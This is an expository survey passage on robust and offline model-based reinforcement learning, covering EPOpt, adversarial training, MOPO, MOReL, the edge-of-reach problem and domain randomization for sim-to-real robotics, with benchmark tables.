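Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, start from a probability distribution over a simulator's parameters. Their main test was a simulated one-legged hopper whose torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia were uncertain. The torso mass, for example, ranged from 3 to 9 with an average of 6. Each round of training has four steps:

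1. Draw 240 sets of parameters.
2. Run the current policy once in each resulting model, for up to 1,000 time steps.
3. Rank the runs by return and keep the worst share ε, for example the worst 10%, or 24 runs.
4. Improve the policy using only those runs.

The objective, known as the conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst share ε of models. With ε = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as ε approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. Training on the worst runs from the beginning was unstable for small ε, because training first has to produce good runs. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the runs for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100.

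They then tested the policies on a grid of hoppers with different parameters.

| Share of worst runs used | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3133 | 1005 | 1516 | 3363 |
| 50% | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| 20% | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| 10% | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| 5% | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

Reducing the share of runs used for each update from 75% to 10% lowered the mean return by about 2% and nearly doubled the 10th percentile. Reducing it further to 5% lowered the mean by another 6% and barely improved the 5th percentile. That left only 12 runs per update, so part of the further loss may come from a shortage of data rather than from caution.

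Policies trained on a single torso mass often fell over when the mass was even slightly different, while the EPOpt policy hopped well across the whole range. In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the mass at 6 during training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when the mass had varied too. So the ensemble gave some protection against an error it did not include. However, all of these tests used the same physics simulator, so they provide little evidence about errors in its equations.

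The true return can fall below EPOpt's score. The score is an average over the worst tenth of the sampled models, so some of those models do worse than the score, and 240 random draws can miss a rare but disastrous combination of parameters. Each model also gets only one run, so the worst tenth includes unlucky starts as well as difficult models.

### Training against an opponent

Pinto and colleagues proposed a different method, RARL, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A second neural network applies disturbing forces to the simulated robot and gains whatever reward the robot's policy loses. The two networks train in turns, so the policy improves against the current disturbances and the disturbances then adapt to the improved policy. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the second network's reward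 steers it toward the trajectories that go worst for the robot, called hard examples in RARL. Random sampling might rarely produce these trajectories.

The forces stand in for errors in the physics. A robot that slides too far because friction is lower than expected behaves much like one pushed from behind. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) repeats this reasoning from Pinto and colleagues and adds that the size of the forces matters, since weak ones leave the task almost unchanged. However, the forces need not be consistent over time. The opponent can push forward at one step and backward at the next, a combination that may not match any single value of friction. RARL can therefore be too pessimistic for the same reason as a rectangular set.

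*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that versions of RARL did poorly on both safety and efficiency with simulated cars, probably because the opponent became too strong for the driving policy to recover. The best method gave the opponent an additional reward, so that the two sides' rewards were no longer exactly opposed, and trained each side against an average of the other's past behavior. This made driving safer and more robust than training without an opponent, but also more conservative.

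### Making the learned model pessimistic

Rigter and colleagues introduced RAMBO in *RAMBO-RL* (2022) for cases where the planner has a fixed set of recordings and cannot gather more. The learned model itself acts as the adversary. RAMBO first fits a transition model to the recordings in the usual way. It then alternates between improving the policy inside the model and changing the model so that the policy does worse there, while keeping the model close to the original fit. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the model's objective as

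minimize V^π(T), subject to: average over the data of d(T_fit, T)² ≤ ξ.

Here V^π(T) is the value of the current policy π in the model T, and T_fit is the original model. The distance d is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for the same event, given the same state and action. In practice, RAMBO adds the constraint to the objective as a penalty, so one training procedure handles both.

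The average covers only recorded states and actions, so elsewhere the model can become as pessimistic as the network allows without raising the average. Even in the data, a state and action that make up one record in a thousand add at most 0.001 to the average, however wrong the model becomes about them. Pessimism therefore tends to concentrate on unfamiliar actions, where the original model is least reliable. But RAMBO changes the network in small steps and can stop before reaching the worst model that satisfies the constraint, so its final score is not a guaranteed lower bound either.

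An earlier method, COMBO, directly lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar situations. Rigter and colleagues argue that this creates false peaks in the value estimates where training can get stuck, and that changing the model instead makes getting stuck less likely. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) reports that RAMBO reached the best results of its time on standard benchmarks.

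### The cost of too much caution

The main objection to worst-case planning is that a wide enough set of models makes it best to do nothing. Adding models to the set can lower a plan's worst-case return but never raise it. Suppose a robot earns 0 in every model if it stays parked. If a delivery earns 10 in every model but one, and in that one the robot falls down a hidden step and loses 50, the worst-case rule keeps the robot parked, however unlikely the step is. The problem is more severe for learned models, because a set that contains every model consistent with the recordings allows any result for an unrecorded action. The safest policy then stays with recorded actions, even if the recordings show poor behavior.

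With narrower sets, the loss in return can be modest. Iyengar tested robust policies on random problems in which the planner decides when to stop a process and collect a reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policies earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy when the estimated probabilities were exactly right, but their worst-case return was more than 2.5 times the ordinary policy's. The two kinds of policy differed in only a few states, which may explain why the loss was small. But the smaller problems had 100 states and a million recorded steps, far more data per state than most robots will have.

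Recent results from learned models are less favorable to worst-case planning. Ni and colleagues' averaging method matched the leading cautious ones. They also prove that the policy with the best average return beats the policy with the best worst case by a definite margin when the data are very lopsided, as in their slot-machine example. They still describe caution as the principle behind most methods that learn from fixed recordings. Their results compare average returns, so they don't settle whether worst-case planning is better when the main goal is to avoid a disaster.

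One remedy is to average over the worst few members, as EPOpt does. This rule picks plan C in the three-plan example, and the hopper results suggest that averaging over the worst 10% can give most of the protection with little drawback. The planner loses the guarantee, since a plan can still do much worse than that average under the few worst models.

Another remedy is to shrink the set of models. Using a single unknown friction value for the whole floor removes the impossible combinations that a rectangular set allows. New data can also rule out models. Rajeswaran and colleagues gave a simulated hopper a mass and friction that were unlikely under EPOpt's initial distribution, then updated the distribution after each trial on that hopper. They found a good policy after 11 trials, while learning without a model needed more than 20,000. Shrinking the set is safe only if the planner has good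 reason to exclude the discarded models, because if the true model is removed, the worst case in the set may no longer be a lower bound on the plan's real performance.

A planner can also judge a plan by its regret, which in a given member is the difference between the best return available there and the plan's own return. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2013) develops this approach as an alternative to maximizing the worst-case return. The table gives the regrets for the three plans.

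| Plan | Regret in Model 1 | Regret in Model 2 | Regret in Model 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Minimizing the largest regret selects plan C, which also has the highest true return. Plan A, which the worst-case rule selects, has a large regret because it earns much less than the best plan if Model 1 is right. If one of the models in the set is right, no other plan on the list would have earned over 3 points more than C. But this bound doesn't guarantee a minimum return.

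Minimizing the largest regret can still lead to inaction. In the delivery example, the largest regret is 10 for staying parked and 50 for delivering, so the robot still stays parked.

Regret also brings back some of the vulnerability to exploitation. One member's overestimate can never raise a plan's worst-case score above the lowest prediction from the others, but under the regret rule it raises the regret of every competing plan. If Model 1 predicted 20 for plan B instead of 12, the largest regrets would be 14 for A, 7 for B and 11 for C, so the rule would choose B, whose true return is 1. Any prediction above 16 would lead to the same choice.

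## Penalizing plans on which the models disagree

A disagreement penalty applies to each simulated step, whereas a worst-case score compares a policy's total returns across models. The policy trains in a learned model, and each step earns its usual reward minus a penalty based on how unreliable the model's prediction seems. The model may still let an agent walk through a wall, but the penalty reduces the reward for that step. Most work on such penalties concerns offline learning, as in RAMBO, where the policy learns from fixed recordings and no new data correct the model's errors.

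### From model error to a lower bound

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) derives the penalty from the error of a single model. Suppose the planner knows the reward function and every reward lies between 0 and r_max.

1. Run the policy in the model for the first j steps and in reality from then on, and call the resulting return W_j. W₀ is the true return, and W_j approaches the return in the model as j grows.
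2. W_j and W_{j+1} differ in a single transition, which happens in reality in one case and in the model in the other. Both then continue in reality. Let V(s′) be the policy's true expected return from state s′ onward, and let G(s, a) be the average of V(s′) when the model picks the next state minus its average when reality does.
3. Adding up these differences gives J_model(π) − J_real(π) = γ × (discounted sum of G), where the sum runs over the steps the policy takes in the model.
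4. V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). Let d(s, a) be the largest difference between the model's and reality's probabilities for the same event at the next step. Then G(s, a) is at most d(s, a) × r_max/(1 − γ).
5. Let u(s, a) be at least as large as d(s, a) for every state and action. Replacing G by its upper bound can only lower the estimate of the true return.

The result is

J_real(π) ≥ J_model(π) − λ × (discounted sum of u), with λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ).

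The right-hand side is the return the policy would earn in the model if every reward were r − λu. Maximizing this penalized return therefore maximizes a lower bound on the true return.

In the maze with the passable wall, the model assigns probability 1 to the agent getting through, but in reality the agent never does, so d = 1. The penalty for that step is γ r_max/(1 − γ), the most that any policy could earn afterwards. It therefore offsets anything the agent could gain from the shortcut, whatever rewards the model predicts on the other side.

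Like the worst-case bound, this one remains valid however long the optimizer searches. Yu and colleagues also limit how much the caution costs. If π̂ is the policy with the best penalized return, then for any other policy π,

J_real(π̂) ≥ J_real(π) − 2λ × (discounted sum of u for π).

This holds because the true return of π̂ is at least its penalized return, which is at least the penalized return of π, which is below the true return of π by at most twice π's total penalty. If π is the policy that made the recordings, the model should be fairly accurate where π goes, so the penalty should be small and π̂ should do about as well as π or better. The same reasoning applies to the best possible policy if it stays where the model is accurate.

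Taken literally, though, the penalty is often too large to use. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, λ is 9, and a 1% error in the model reduces the reward by 0.09 per step. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, and the same error reduces it by 0.99 per step, nearly the maximum reward. λ can be smaller if the value V changes only gradually between nearby states. The planner can then measure error as the distance between the predicted and actual next states, but Yu and colleagues point out that the assumption about V is generally impossible to verify.

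### What replaces the bound in practice

Computing d(s, a) requires the real transition probabilities, and a planner that had those wouldn't need a model. The proof assumes that a valid u is available. In practice, researchers estimate u from an ensemble.

Each ensemble member in MOPO predicts a distribution over the next state, and the uncertainty estimate u is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts, not the disagreement between members. The penalty is therefore large when five members all predict the same wide distribution and small when they make confident but different predictions. Yu and colleagues wanted to capture randomness in the world as well as missing knowledge, and they acknowledge that their estimate has no guarantee. Many later methods instead use the spread of the members' predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives r − λu as the generic formula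 and describes u as typically ensemble disagreement in MOPO-style methods.

With either estimate, the proof fails at step 5, because u may be smaller than the error. The theory also no longer determines λ, so it has to be tuned, higher if u tends to underestimate the error and lower if u tends to overestimate it. For most datasets, Yu and colleagues tried λ = 1 and λ = 5, each with simulated runs of one step and of five, and reported the combination with the best final performance, but someone who had only the recordings could not choose this way.

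### MOPO

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train seven networks on the recordings and keep the five that predict 1,000 held-out transitions best.
2. Pick a recorded state at random and simulate the current policy from there for a few steps, choosing a random member for each step.
3. Subtract λu from each predicted reward.
4. Improve the policy on a mixture of 5% real and 95% simulated steps.
5. Return to step 2.

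The tests used simulated bodies in MuJoCo. In some, the task matched the recordings. In others, Yu and colleagues changed the task, so that a half-cheetah recorded running had to jump as it ran, and an ant recorded running straight ahead had to run at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns under four kinds of penalty.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, same task | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, 30° |
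|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6406 ± 35 | 4017 ± 144 | 2531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6449 ± 115 | 3577 ± 461 | 2256 ± 288 |
| The model's true error | 6984 ± 148 | 3819 ± 136 | none |
| No penalty | 6409 ± 429 | −981 ± 5625 | 19 ± 49 |

On the half-cheetah's original task, the penalty did not change the average return, although returns varied less between training runs. On the new tasks it seemed essential. The jumping result is less clear than it looks, because unpenalized returns varied widely between runs, with a spread of 5625. MBPO, the earlier method that MOPO extends, has no penalty and averaged 2971 on the same task. The ant result is clearer evidence, since MBPO scored only 14 there.

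MOPO also exceeded the best recorded run on both new tasks (1809 for jumping and 2312 for the ant), so the penalty did not confine the policy to recorded behavior. But at 45 degrees the ant earned 2571, somewhat below the best recorded run for that angle. At 60 degrees it earned 841, less than half of the best recorded run, and at 90 degrees it earned −503.

In theory, penalizing the model's true error should work best, but in one row of the table, for jumping, it did no better than penalizing the estimated error. Perhaps the estimate was already good enough, or perhaps the penalty helped for some other reason.

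### MOReL

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, replace the gradual charge with a hard limit. They divide all combinations of state and action into known and unknown. In theory, a combination is known if the model's transition probabilities are guaranteed to be within α of the real ones. In practice, they train four networks from different random starts and compute

disc(s, a) = largest distance between any two members' predicted next states.

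MOReL treats a state-action pair as unknown if the models' predictions for it differ by more than a threshold. When the policy takes an unknown action in the model, the run moves to a halt state, which it never leaves and where every step receives a reward of −κ. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in MOPO's softer penalty, which lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

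The halting model also gives an approximate lower bound. Let rewards lie between −R and R, and set κ = R. Then, leaving aside errors about where runs start,

J_halt(π) ≤ J_real(π) + 2γRα/(1 − γ)².

With R = 1, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the halting model can overstate the return by at most 1.8, where returns range from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 198 and returns range from −100 to 100, so the bound is almost uninformative.

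If the best policy would first do something unknown at step t, the possible loss from being cautious is proportional to γ^t. With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 0.90 for t = 10 and below 0.01 for t = 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from the recordings can do much better in the worst case.

MOReL had the best score on 12 of 20 datasets. A plain version that planned in the learned model without a halt state matched some earlier methods at first, but in three of the four bodies its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. With MOReL, the return in the halting model rose with the real return and never exceeded it by much, as one would expect if the halt state prevents model exploitation. The quality of the recordings still mattered a great deal. An ant trained on data from a random policy earned 1001, compared with 3663 on data from a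 partly trained policy.

It is less certain which part of MOReL produced these results. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found no halt state in the released code, and a halting penalty significantly different from the published one. Stopping on disagreement may well have helped in some form, but the tested program differed somewhat from the algorithm in the proof.

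### Scores since 2020

Most of this research reports scores on D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated bodies. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Kidambi and colleagues compared methods on 12 datasets, ranging from random behavior to a mixture of medium and expert behavior. They reported average scores of 64.4 for MOReL, 54.9 for CQL (a method that learns values directly from the data, with no transition model) and 36.6 for MOPO.

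In the 2026 comparison by Ni and colleagues, MOPO averages 70.3 on the corresponding 12 datasets, nearly double its score in the 2020 table, so the two tables aren't comparable. In the newer table, MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalizes uncertainty, averages 80.0. Two cautious methods from 2025, SUMO and VIPO, average 81.5 and 83.6. The gains since 2023 have been small, and on several datasets the best scores are already above 110.

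Both of the 2020 designs are still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs in an absorbing state, as MOReL does, but gives that state a reward of 0 rather than a large negative one.

Other recent work moves back toward judging policies by the worse members. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, rank the members at each step by the future value each predicts, then average the lowest few predictions, giving more weight to the lower ones. They prove a bound on how much the resulting score can exceed the true return if the ensemble contains the true dynamics, which is the strictest form of coverage. If the true dynamics may be missing, the bound gains a term that depends on their distance from the members.

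### Whether disagreement tracks error

Models tend to disagree more where their predictions are wrong. Lin and colleagues cite *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* as showing that epistemic uncertainty correlates strongly with prediction error outside the training data. Ni and colleagues also report that disagreement correlates with prediction error. In their test on half-cheetah recordings, the correlation coefficient was 0.80 for error accumulated over long simulated runs.

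But the lower bound needs more than a correlation. It needs u to be at least as large as the error at every state and action the policy visits. Suppose disagreement is twice the error in 999 situations out of 1,000, and in the last one the members agree on a wrong prediction that looks profitable. The correlation could still be high, but an optimizer would be drawn to the one exception. (Errors that all the members share are a separate problem, since no measure of their spread can reveal them.)

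Young's proofs of the two failures of disagreement mentioned earlier assume different conditions. In the first theorem, disagreement vanishes because there is a single best prediction given the data, and training brings every network to that prediction from any random initialization.

Young tested this on a version of the hidden-bit problem in which the outcome matches the bit 90% of the time and the data contain no information about the bit. The best prediction is 50%, and every well-trained network learns to make it. An ensemble that represented the uncertainty properly would have half its members predicting 10% and half predicting 90%. The spread among eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats at the start to 0.00035 after 30,000 training steps. The correct value was 0.368 throughout.

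The second theorem covers networks that fit one fixed dataset exactly, and Young considers this case the closest to an ordinary ensemble. It concerns linear models with more weights than records. Training changes the weights only in directions that the data inform and leaves the rest at their random starting values. For a new input x, the variance of the members' predictions is therefore

α² × (length of the part of x that the data do not cover)²,

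where α is the scale of the starting weights. The correct variance has the same form, with α replaced by τ, the scale on which the true weights vary. If α is a third of τ, the ensemble understates the variance ninefold. With 60 weights, 20 records and 256 members, the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

Adjusting λ can correct the penalty in only one of the two failures. In the linear case, disagreement is zero where the data determine the answer and grows where they do not. Only its scale is wrong, and by the same factor everywhere, so the right λ would correct it. In the first case, disagreement is zero, so the penalty is zero for any λ. According to Young, practical ensembles lie somewhere between the two.

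### Rescaling the spread

If the problem is mainly scale, held-out data may help fix it. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, which sets error margins without assuming a particular distribution. The method sets aside part of the data, measures the prediction error on each held-out record, and finds the margin q that covers a chosen share of the errors, say 90%. The error on a new record from the same source then falls within q with about that probability.

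UNIQ applies this to an ensemble that predicts the value of each state rather than the next state, so it has no transition model to exploit. It divides the spread of the members' predictions in each state by q. If this ratio is above 1, UNIQ treats the state as poorly covered and estimates its value more cautiously, and if it is below 1, less cautiously.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine D4RL datasets. IQL, the method it builds on, is equally cautious everywhere and averaged 81.6. EDAC, which trains a much larger ensemble of value networks, reached 92.9, but Upadhyay estimates that it needs ten times as much memory. The evidence for calibration comes mostly from one comparison, in which removing the rescaling lowered the score on recordings of a hopper from 59.3 to 16.1. The size of this effect is uncertain because the comparison used a single training run and the main results give a score of 101.6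 for the same dataset.

Rescaling by q makes spreads comparable between tasks, but Upadhyay says it gives no guarantee for individual states. The held-out records come from the same source as the training data, so they show how large the errors are on similar data, whereas a planner needs error estimates for the states an optimized policy would reach. UNIQ still needed a penalty weight chosen for each task. A weight of 1 gave 77.4 on one walker dataset and 13.7 on the hopper recordings.

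### Failure with a perfect model

The usual explanation for why penalties help is that they stop the policy from exploiting errors in the model. If so, a perfect model should need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. Perfect models in an ensemble all agree, so every penalty based on model uncertainty falls to zero.

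The table compares MOBILE with RAVL, a method that Sims and colleagues designed in response to what they found.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
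| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Sims and colleagues describe the existing methods as failing completely. That description is fair for five of the nine datasets they tested, where the score fell by more than 80%, but on two of the half-cheetah datasets the score barely changed. Still, any large drop is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that these methods fail by exploiting model errors, because a perfect model has none.

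The cause lies in how these methods handle the end of a simulated run. A run of five steps covers only a small part of a task that may last 1,000, so a second network estimates the return still to come. Training updates this value estimate Q by the rule

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. Some states are reachable only on the last step of a run, whatever the policy does. They appear in the rule as s′ but never as s, so training uses their values without ever correcting them. Sims and colleagues call them edge-of-reach states. If the network happens to overestimate one of them, the policy steers toward it, and the rule passes the error back to earlier states. The estimates then grow without limit.

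The recorded numbers fit this account better than they fit model exploitation. In the failed runs, the simulated rewards stayed below 10 per step and were no higher than the true rewards, so the policy was not collecting false rewards inside the model. The value estimates in those runs would have required simulated rewards of around 100 million per step.

Sims and colleagues also reproduced the failure in a toy problem, where a point moves around a plane under perfectly known rules. The task lasted 30 steps, but training used runs of 10. The policy improved at first, then headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards. Correcting the values of just the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states used in training, solved the problem.

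RAVL drops the penalty on model uncertainty. It trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. Their estimates differ most for states whose values the networks never learned, so the lowest estimate is especially conservative there. As the table shows, RAVL works with both the learned model and the true one.

The older penalties probably worked partly by accident, because model uncertainty is higher far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. Sims and colleagues found that the penalties in existing methods are positively correlated with the spread of RAVL's value networks. This would also explain why penalizing the true error gave MOPO no advantage at jumping.

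This is consistent with the derivation of the lower bound, which assumes that the optimizer finds the best policy for the penalized model over the whole task. But it means that high D4RL scores are weak evidence that penalties prevent model exploitation. Sims and colleagues note that learned models for these benchmarks are already very accurate, so errors in the transitions may matter more elsewhere. Other settings, such as the fireball game, provide more direct evidence of exploitation.

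The edge-of-reach problem is exploitation in a broader sense, in which the optimizer takes advantage of errors in the estimate of later rewards rather than in the predicted transitions. A penalty based on disagreement about the next state catches these errors only when uncertainty about the next state happens to coincide with uncertainty about later rewards.

### Long runs without a penalty

Ni and colleagues challenge the usual explanation from another direction. Their averaging method, called NEUBAY, subtracts no penalty and relies on long simulated runs to keep the value estimates from inflating. After H simulated steps, the training target for the current action is

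r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H × (estimated value of the last state).

With γ = 0.99, the value estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. Longer runs therefore rely less on this estimate of later rewards and more on rewards predicted by the model, but errors in the predicted states accumulate.

NEUBAY limits this accumulation in two ways. Layer normalization inside each network rescales the signals to a fixed size, which caps how far the predicted state can move in one step, so it cannot grow exponentially. The method also stops a run when the members disagree more than they do anywhere in the recordings. Unlike MOReL, it applies no penalty for stopping and uses the value estimate to account for the rest of the task.

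Ni and colleagues tested stricter limits by stopping runs at a lower level of disagreement. On the 12 D4RL walking and running datasets, the average score was 80.1 at the original limit. It fell to 69.6 when the limit was the 99.9th percentile of disagreement on the recorded steps, to 45.1 at the 99th percentile and to 22.5 at the 90th. If exploitation were the main problem, scores should have risen, because stopping earlier should leave the policy less room to exploit the model. The stricter limits also led to severely inflated value estimates, much as in the experiments by Sims and colleagues.

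Reducing the ensemble from 100 networks to 20 also lowered the average on the same datasets to 71.6, and reducing it to 5 lowered the average to 65.9. MOPO keeps 5 networks, which may be too few to represent the uncertainty that the data leave when the runs are long.

Ni and colleagues then put the penalty back, scaling disagreement by its average over the recordings.

| Penalty weight | D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | NeoRL (9) | Robot arm (3) | Ant in a maze (4) |
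|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

NeoRL is a second collection of walking and running data, recorded from policies that vary their actions less. The last two columns leave out tasks on which the method scored about zero. On average, a small penalty didn't help and a large one lowered scores. The comparison somewhat favors the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for that version and kept them the same when they added the penalty. They tuned those settings by performance in the real environment, as is common in this field.

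The averages hide large differences between datasets. On medium-quality hopper recordings, restoring the penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately varied behavior, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow behavior. When recordings are narrow, most actions are unfamiliar and the ensemble's members have little basis for predicting their effects, so an average over the ensemble may not be informative. On the ant mazes, the best cautious method that uses a model scored 64.9, against 28.8 for NEUBAY over all six datasets.

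NEUBAY's results are evidence against the view that offline learning always needs a penalty to prevent exploitation. The method still relies on disagreement to decide where to stop trusting the model. Ni and colleagues did not test a limit looser than the highest disagreement in the recordings, so it is unclear how the policy would behave if its runs could continue into completely unfamiliar states.

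The best amount of caution may also depend on what the policy does next. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a range of policies on the same recordings, from one that sought only high predicted return to one that mainly avoided uncertainty, and then continued their training in the real environment. The most cautious policy earned the highest return when the task stayed the same, but the least cautious one did when the rewards and the dynamics changed. A single fixed λ would set this balance before the new task is known, so the method keeps a pool of policies and chooses among them as it acts.

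## Randomizing a simulator's parameters in robotics

In domain randomization, each choice of friction, mass and delay defines another plausible simulator. Engineers train one policy on a random selection of these simulators, then run it on the real robot without further training.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, state the objective as

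max over π of [ average over μ drawn from ρ of J_μ(π) ],

where μ is one setting of all the varied parameters, ρ is the distribution that the settings come from, and J_μ(π) is the policy's return in the simulator with that setting. This is the average rule from the three-plan example, extended to a continuous range of models. EPOpt starts from a similar distribution but concentrates on the worst runs.

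The average rule is harder to exploit with thousands of settings than with three models. Suppose a trick earns 12 in the settings where it works and 1 in the others, while a legitimate plan earns 7 in all of them. The trick has the higher average only if it works in more than 6/11 (about 55%) of the settings. Training therefore eliminates a trick that needs one exact friction value, but not one that works at any friction.

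### One training run

Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a random target on a table. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the parameters to vary and a range for each. Peng and colleagues varied 95, including the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the puck's friction and the height of the table.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter. Most values stay fixed for the whole episode, which lasts about four seconds, but the sensor noise and the delay between actions change at every step.
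3. Run the current policy in that simulator and store the result. The policy doesn't see the parameter values.
4. Improve the policy on a batch of 128 stored episodes, then return to step 2.
5. After about 8,000 updates, copy the policy to the real arm.

Simulating all this took about 8 hours on a 100-core cluster. The real robot matters only in step 1, where the ranges have to be picked by someone who knows roughly what the arm and the puck weigh.

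### The envelope of noise

Engineers vary friction in a simulator partly because nobody knows its exact value. They also do it to keep the optimizer from relying on peculiarities of the simulator, which is a reason to vary even quantities they know well. This second reason comes from evolutionary robotics, in which a program tests many small neural networks as robot controllers, keeps those that score well and changes them at random.

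In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. They evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and for finding a lamp, and gave the simulated sensors and motors no noise, as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, or twice as much. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level. They scored by eye, from 0 to 10, how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulation.

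| Noise in the simulator | Match, avoiding obstacles | Match, finding the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are subjective and the samples are small, but the behavior of individual controllers shows what went wrong. In the simulator without noise, one controller turned exactly 90 degrees every time and circled the room forever. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this route and hit objects on the side where its controller could not detect them.

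Evolution also exploited too much noise in the simulator. One controller drove forward only when a sensor on each side registered enough light at the same time. When the robot faced the lamp, neither sensor received enough light, but the simulator's doubled noise repeatedly pushed both readings high enough. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

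Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concludes that noise which is always present is just another feature that a controller can depend on. The simulator has to change between trials as well as within them. Jakobi's method has three steps:

1. List the interactions between robot and world that the task needs, and model them roughly. These are the base set.
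2. Vary everything else in the simulator from trial to trial, so widely that a controller relying on it cannot score well every time. This step is aimed at exploitation.
3. Vary the base set a little from trial to trial, enough to cover the difference between the model and reality. This step is aimed at ignorance of the true values.

Jakobi tested the method on a T-shaped maze. The Khepera drove up a corridor, passed a light on one side and had to turn toward that side at the junction. The simulator had about 300 lines of code and did not model the junction. When the robot reached the end of one straight corridor, the program put it in the middle of a second one, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall arbitrary, high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. Only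 a controller that ignored those readings could score well in every trial.

Evolution in simulation took about four hours, and Jakobi estimates that the same number of trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. One evolved network turned the right way in all 60 real trials. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any of the simulated corridors, which were between 13 and 23 cm. The approach also worked for a legged robot with sixteen motors.

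According to Jakobi, the hard part is finding all the features that need to vary, because most of them arise by accident when someone writes the simulator. Controllers can also handle only so much variation, and beyond that limit no reliable controller evolves.

### Random textures for real cameras

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to vision. They trained networks on simulated pictures to locate an object on a table. They did not try to make the pictures realistic. Every surface had a random color, gradient or checker pattern, the lights and camera moved from picture to picture, and up to ten irrelevant objects lay on the table. Because a cube could be blue in one picture and checkered in the next, the network had to recognize it by shape and size.

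On 480 real webcam images of eight shapes, the networks' average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. Using two of these networks, a robot picked up the right object from a cluttered table in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy dropped significantly when the networks were trained with fewer than 1,000 random textures. Leaving the irrelevant objects out of the training pictures raised the error on cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Removing the random image noise made almost no difference.

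In a later experiment at OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained networks to judge the orientation of a Rubik's cube from images (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). The network trained on randomized images had an average error of 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images. The network trained without randomization had an average error of 4.0 degrees in simulation but 128.8 degrees on real images, which is about what random guessing would give. As in the fireball game, the version that scored better in simulation failed in reality.

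### Pushing a puck

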